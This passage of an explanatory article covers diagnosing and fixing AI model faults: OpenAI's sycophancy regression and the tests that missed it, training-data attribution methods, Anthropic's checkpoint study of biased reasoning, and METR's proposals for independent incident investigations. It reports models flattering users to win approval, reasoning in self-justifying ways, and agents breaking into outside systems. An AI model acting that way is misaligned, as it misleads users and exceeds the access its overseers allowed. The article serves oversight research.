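| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Primary and one new signal | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Primary and both new signals | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Training still favours honesty when either new signal is added alone, but adding both reverses the preference. The fault is in the weights the developers gave the signals, not in the signals themselves. The thumbs data, for example, correctly records which replies users liked. The fault also involves masking, because the primary signal had been compensating for a tendency that the thumbs data brought out.

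OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that the changes "may have played a part". It doesn't publish the weights of the reward signals, what the primary signal measures, or how often the old and new models flattered users. It also reports no training runs with one change left out, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the sycophancy came from the changes interacting. OpenAI says that a user's history stored in memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. The account is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than in the goblin case.

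### How the update got through

OpenAI is more specific about why its tests didn't stop the release. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on stored questions, generally looked good, but none of the ones required before a launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went by the users' response, which it now calls the wrong decision.

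The trial was especially unlikely to catch this fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also the source of the new reward. A model that has learned to earn approval by flattery will do well on a test that counts approval. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping at least one test that doesn't share a source with any reward signal. For instance, they could ask the model about plans that experts have already judged to be bad.

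The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and says that behaviour problems can now block a launch.

The rollback worked because the earlier weights still existed and didn't have the fault to the same degree. OpenAI had no equally simple option with the goblins, which had built up over several models. Even after a rollback, a developer should check that the withdrawn model's responses, and the approval they received, don't end up in later training data.

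### Finding the examples responsible

OpenAI could look for goblins with a text search, but sycophancy has no such telltale word. *Training-data attribution* tries to find the examples behind a behaviour without knowing beforehand what they look like. Most of its methods descend from *influence functions*, which estimate how the loss on a chosen output would change if the developer removed one training example and trained again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the basic formula for the influence of a training example z on an output z′:

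I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

θ* stands for the trained weights. The gradient on the right is the direction in which z pushes them. H, the Hessian, records how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move, and its inverse turns the push into an estimate of how far the weights would shift. The gradient on the left converts that shift into a change in the loss on z′. Dividing by the number of training examples, n, gives the predicted effect of removing z.

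A model with a single weight is small enough to check by hand. It learns one number, a return limit, from ten shops, nine of which allow 30 days and one 60. With a loss of half the squared error, H is 1 and the trained model answers with the average, 33. Engineers want to know which examples pulled the answer towards 60, so they take "60" as the output z′:

| Example removed | Predicted change in the loss on "60" | Actual change after retraining |
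|---|---|---|
| The shop with 60 days | (33 − 60)(33 − 60) / 10 = 72.9 | 85.5 |
| One shop with 30 days | (33 − 60)(33 − 30) / 10 = −8.1 | −8.9 |

The formula identifies the right example and gets the sizes roughly right. Its errors come from treating the removal of an example as a very small change, which isn't accurate when there are only ten.

Nobody can compute the formula exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it. The method requires the inverse of the Hessian, which has one entry for every pair of weights. Even for a small model with 100 million weights, that is 10¹⁶ entries, or about 20 petabytes at two bytes each. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and compares gradients directly, while K-FAC approximates the Hessian for each layer using much smaller matrices. The theory also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural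 networks.

### How accurate is attribution?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested these approximations on models for which they already knew many of the influential training sentences. They chose a property that a model could learn, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and removed the training sentences that contained it. Then they trained one model on all the data and another on the reduced data. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the reduced one got wrong, because there the removed sentences had evidently made the difference. Finally, they used each method to pick the ten most influential sentences and counted how many were among those they had removed.

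With the largest models, the best result was 86%, for a pattern with quantifiers ("there are few cars" but not "there are all cars"). The best result was 30% for reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself") and at most 35% for facts. BM25, an ordinary keyword search, found the reflexives perfectly, presumably because the test sentences differed only in that word, but it did worse than the best influence method on facts and most of the other patterns.

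A sentence outside the removed set may still be a correct answer. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top sentences from K-FAC on the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris without France, and 19% contained both. Some of the sentences were very short, such as a place and date, because the scoring method gives a single name more weight when little else surrounds it.

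The figures also come from favourable conditions, because the method had pairs of nearly identical sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and ranked training sentences by the difference in their influence on the two. For reflexives and words such as "anymore", leaving out the incorrect sentence made the method much less useful. The shop's engineers could build such a pair for refunds, since they know that "60 days" should be "30 days". It's less clear what the correct counterpart of a sycophantic conversation would be.

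Newer methods change what they attribute or how they estimate it:

- *Concept Influence* (2026) replaces the loss on one output with any measurable behaviour that varies smoothly with the weights. An engineer could then ask which examples encouraged flattery in general, if there were a good measure of flattery.
- *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains one copy of the model towards the output in question and another away from it. It ranks the training examples by how much their own loss differs between the two copies.

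Because the methods can disagree, the choice of method may affect who is blamed. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several and report the one that supports their claim. A developer who says that a harmful behaviour didn't come from a particular dataset should therefore name the method in advance or report the results of several.

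### Retraining without the suspected data

The more direct test is to remove the suspected examples and train again. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) says that theory calls for retraining with one example left out at a time, but that this takes so much computation that researchers also rely on other tests. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours of processor time for all their work, including failed runs, though their models were tiny by current standards.

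An investigator also learns little from leaving out one example when thousands of others influence the model in the same way. If GPT-5.5's training data contained 5,000 mentions of goblins, removing any one of them would have almost no effect. Attribution estimates also become less accurate when the training data contains redundant or distracting documents, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026).

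Researchers therefore often check attribution on groups of examples. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train models on many random subsets, predict each model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset, and measure how well the predicted ranking of outputs matches the real one. Adding up the scores assumes that examples don't interact. If either of two groups of examples is enough to teach a habit, the sum will overstate the effect of removing only one.

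Removing even a large group of training examples may not remove the behaviour, so a fault that survives retraining may still have come from the suspected data. The Wikipedia model in *Under the Influence* answered correctly for about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported. For these facts, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names in the fact and, for rarer names, sentences that mentioned only one. After retraining, the model got only 261 of these facts wrong. Related sentences may have been enough for it to predict the rest, or the filter may have missed some evidence. A few answers even improved. For instance, once Warsaw was removed from the data, it no longer competed with Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

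A version of the test that needs less compute starts from a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and continues training from there in two ways. Anthropic did this in September 2026 while looking for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. It had found a severe case in Claude Mythos 5. It used other models to search the training records and found milder forms in 3.4% of the model's reinforcement-learning episodes early in training and 2.0% late. Because the rate didn't rise, Anthropic thinks its tasks weren't directly rewarding the behaviour. It found no single root cause.

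The comparison from a shared checkpoint was more informative. One continuation included more tasks that teach a model to respect limits, for example by making the task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepts this. The other became the released Mythos 5. Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 5.2 |
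| Continued with more of these tasks | 2.8 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |

Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. The experiment suggests that training lacked something that would have reduced the behaviour. It doesn't show where the behaviour came from, and the shared checkpoint already had more of it than either continuation. Developers can still act on this kind of result by adding a process that prevents the fault, even if they don't yet know what creates it.

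### Suppressing a fault or repairing it

OpenAI used several kinds of repair on the goblins, and each left something different in place:

| Repair | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | The current model's replies | The habit in the weights |
| Removing the reward signal | What later training encourages | The habit in existing models and in reused responses |
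| Filtering the training data | What later models copy | Existing models, and any examples the filter misses |
| Training a new model after both changes | The weights | Anything that nobody has identified as a source |

The instruction went into Codex because GPT-5.5 was already trained. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which tells the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant. Developers can add a line like this within hours, and it may be enough for a harmless habit. But it applies only where someone adds it, and it also forbids ordinary animal metaphors that nobody had complained about. A similar one-line correction, Anthropic's 25-word limit in Claude Code, lowered a test score by 3%.

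Filters have the same trade-off between missing cases and catching too much. If OpenAI had filtered its training data only for "goblin" and "gremlin", it would have missed the mentions of raccoons, while a filter for every creature would have removed legitimate mentions of frogs. For sycophancy, someone would first have to build a classifier that recognises it, and the classifier's mistakes would affect the next model.

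An instruction that suppresses a fault can also hide the failure of a later repair, so engineers should leave it out when they test a new model. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instructions. It offered the command as a joke, but anyone can use it to run this test.

When a fault is serious, it makes sense to suppress it first with an instruction or a rollback, then remove both the process that created it and the one that maintains it. Retraining is worthwhile when the behaviour is harmful or appears in too many settings for an instruction to cover. For most verbal tics, a developer can reasonably wait for the next model, as long as its training data is free of them.

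### METR's call for outside investigations

OpenAI wrote both of these accounts itself, and outsiders can't check them or Anthropic's post-mortems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, wants independent researchers to lead or closely review such work after serious incidents. It proposed this on 28 July 2026 in "How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents", after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test.

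The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions METR wants answered. Some concern the incident itself, such as which models took part and whether they tried to deceive anyone. Others concern training, including whether investigators can trace the misbehaviour to particular reinforcement-learning runs that reinforced it, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. Answering the last question would distinguish an instruction that hides a behaviour from a change to the rewards behind it.

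A bad action can have an innocent explanation, which is one reason to ask about its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that an action alone doesn't establish that a model is misaligned, and that researchers who looked more closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. For example, a model may have misunderstood its instructions. Retraining it to be less deceptive would then target a fault it doesn't have.

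METR asks for permission to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest investigations, it also suggests retraining the model without parts of the data to measure their effect. Retraining a large model from scratch would be extremely expensive, so investigators would probably have to continue from a checkpoint, as Anthropic did. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

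METR's first investigation at OpenAI was much smaller. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days there in total. According to METR's August report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, earlier incidents from training were out of scope, so the investigation could hardly show where the behaviour came from. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR of incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It will initially last eight weeks, with an extension possible if both sides agree. Anthropic's description of METR's access mentions transcripts and staff but not training data. Without that data, METR would have difficulty getting further than Anthropic's own search for a root cause.
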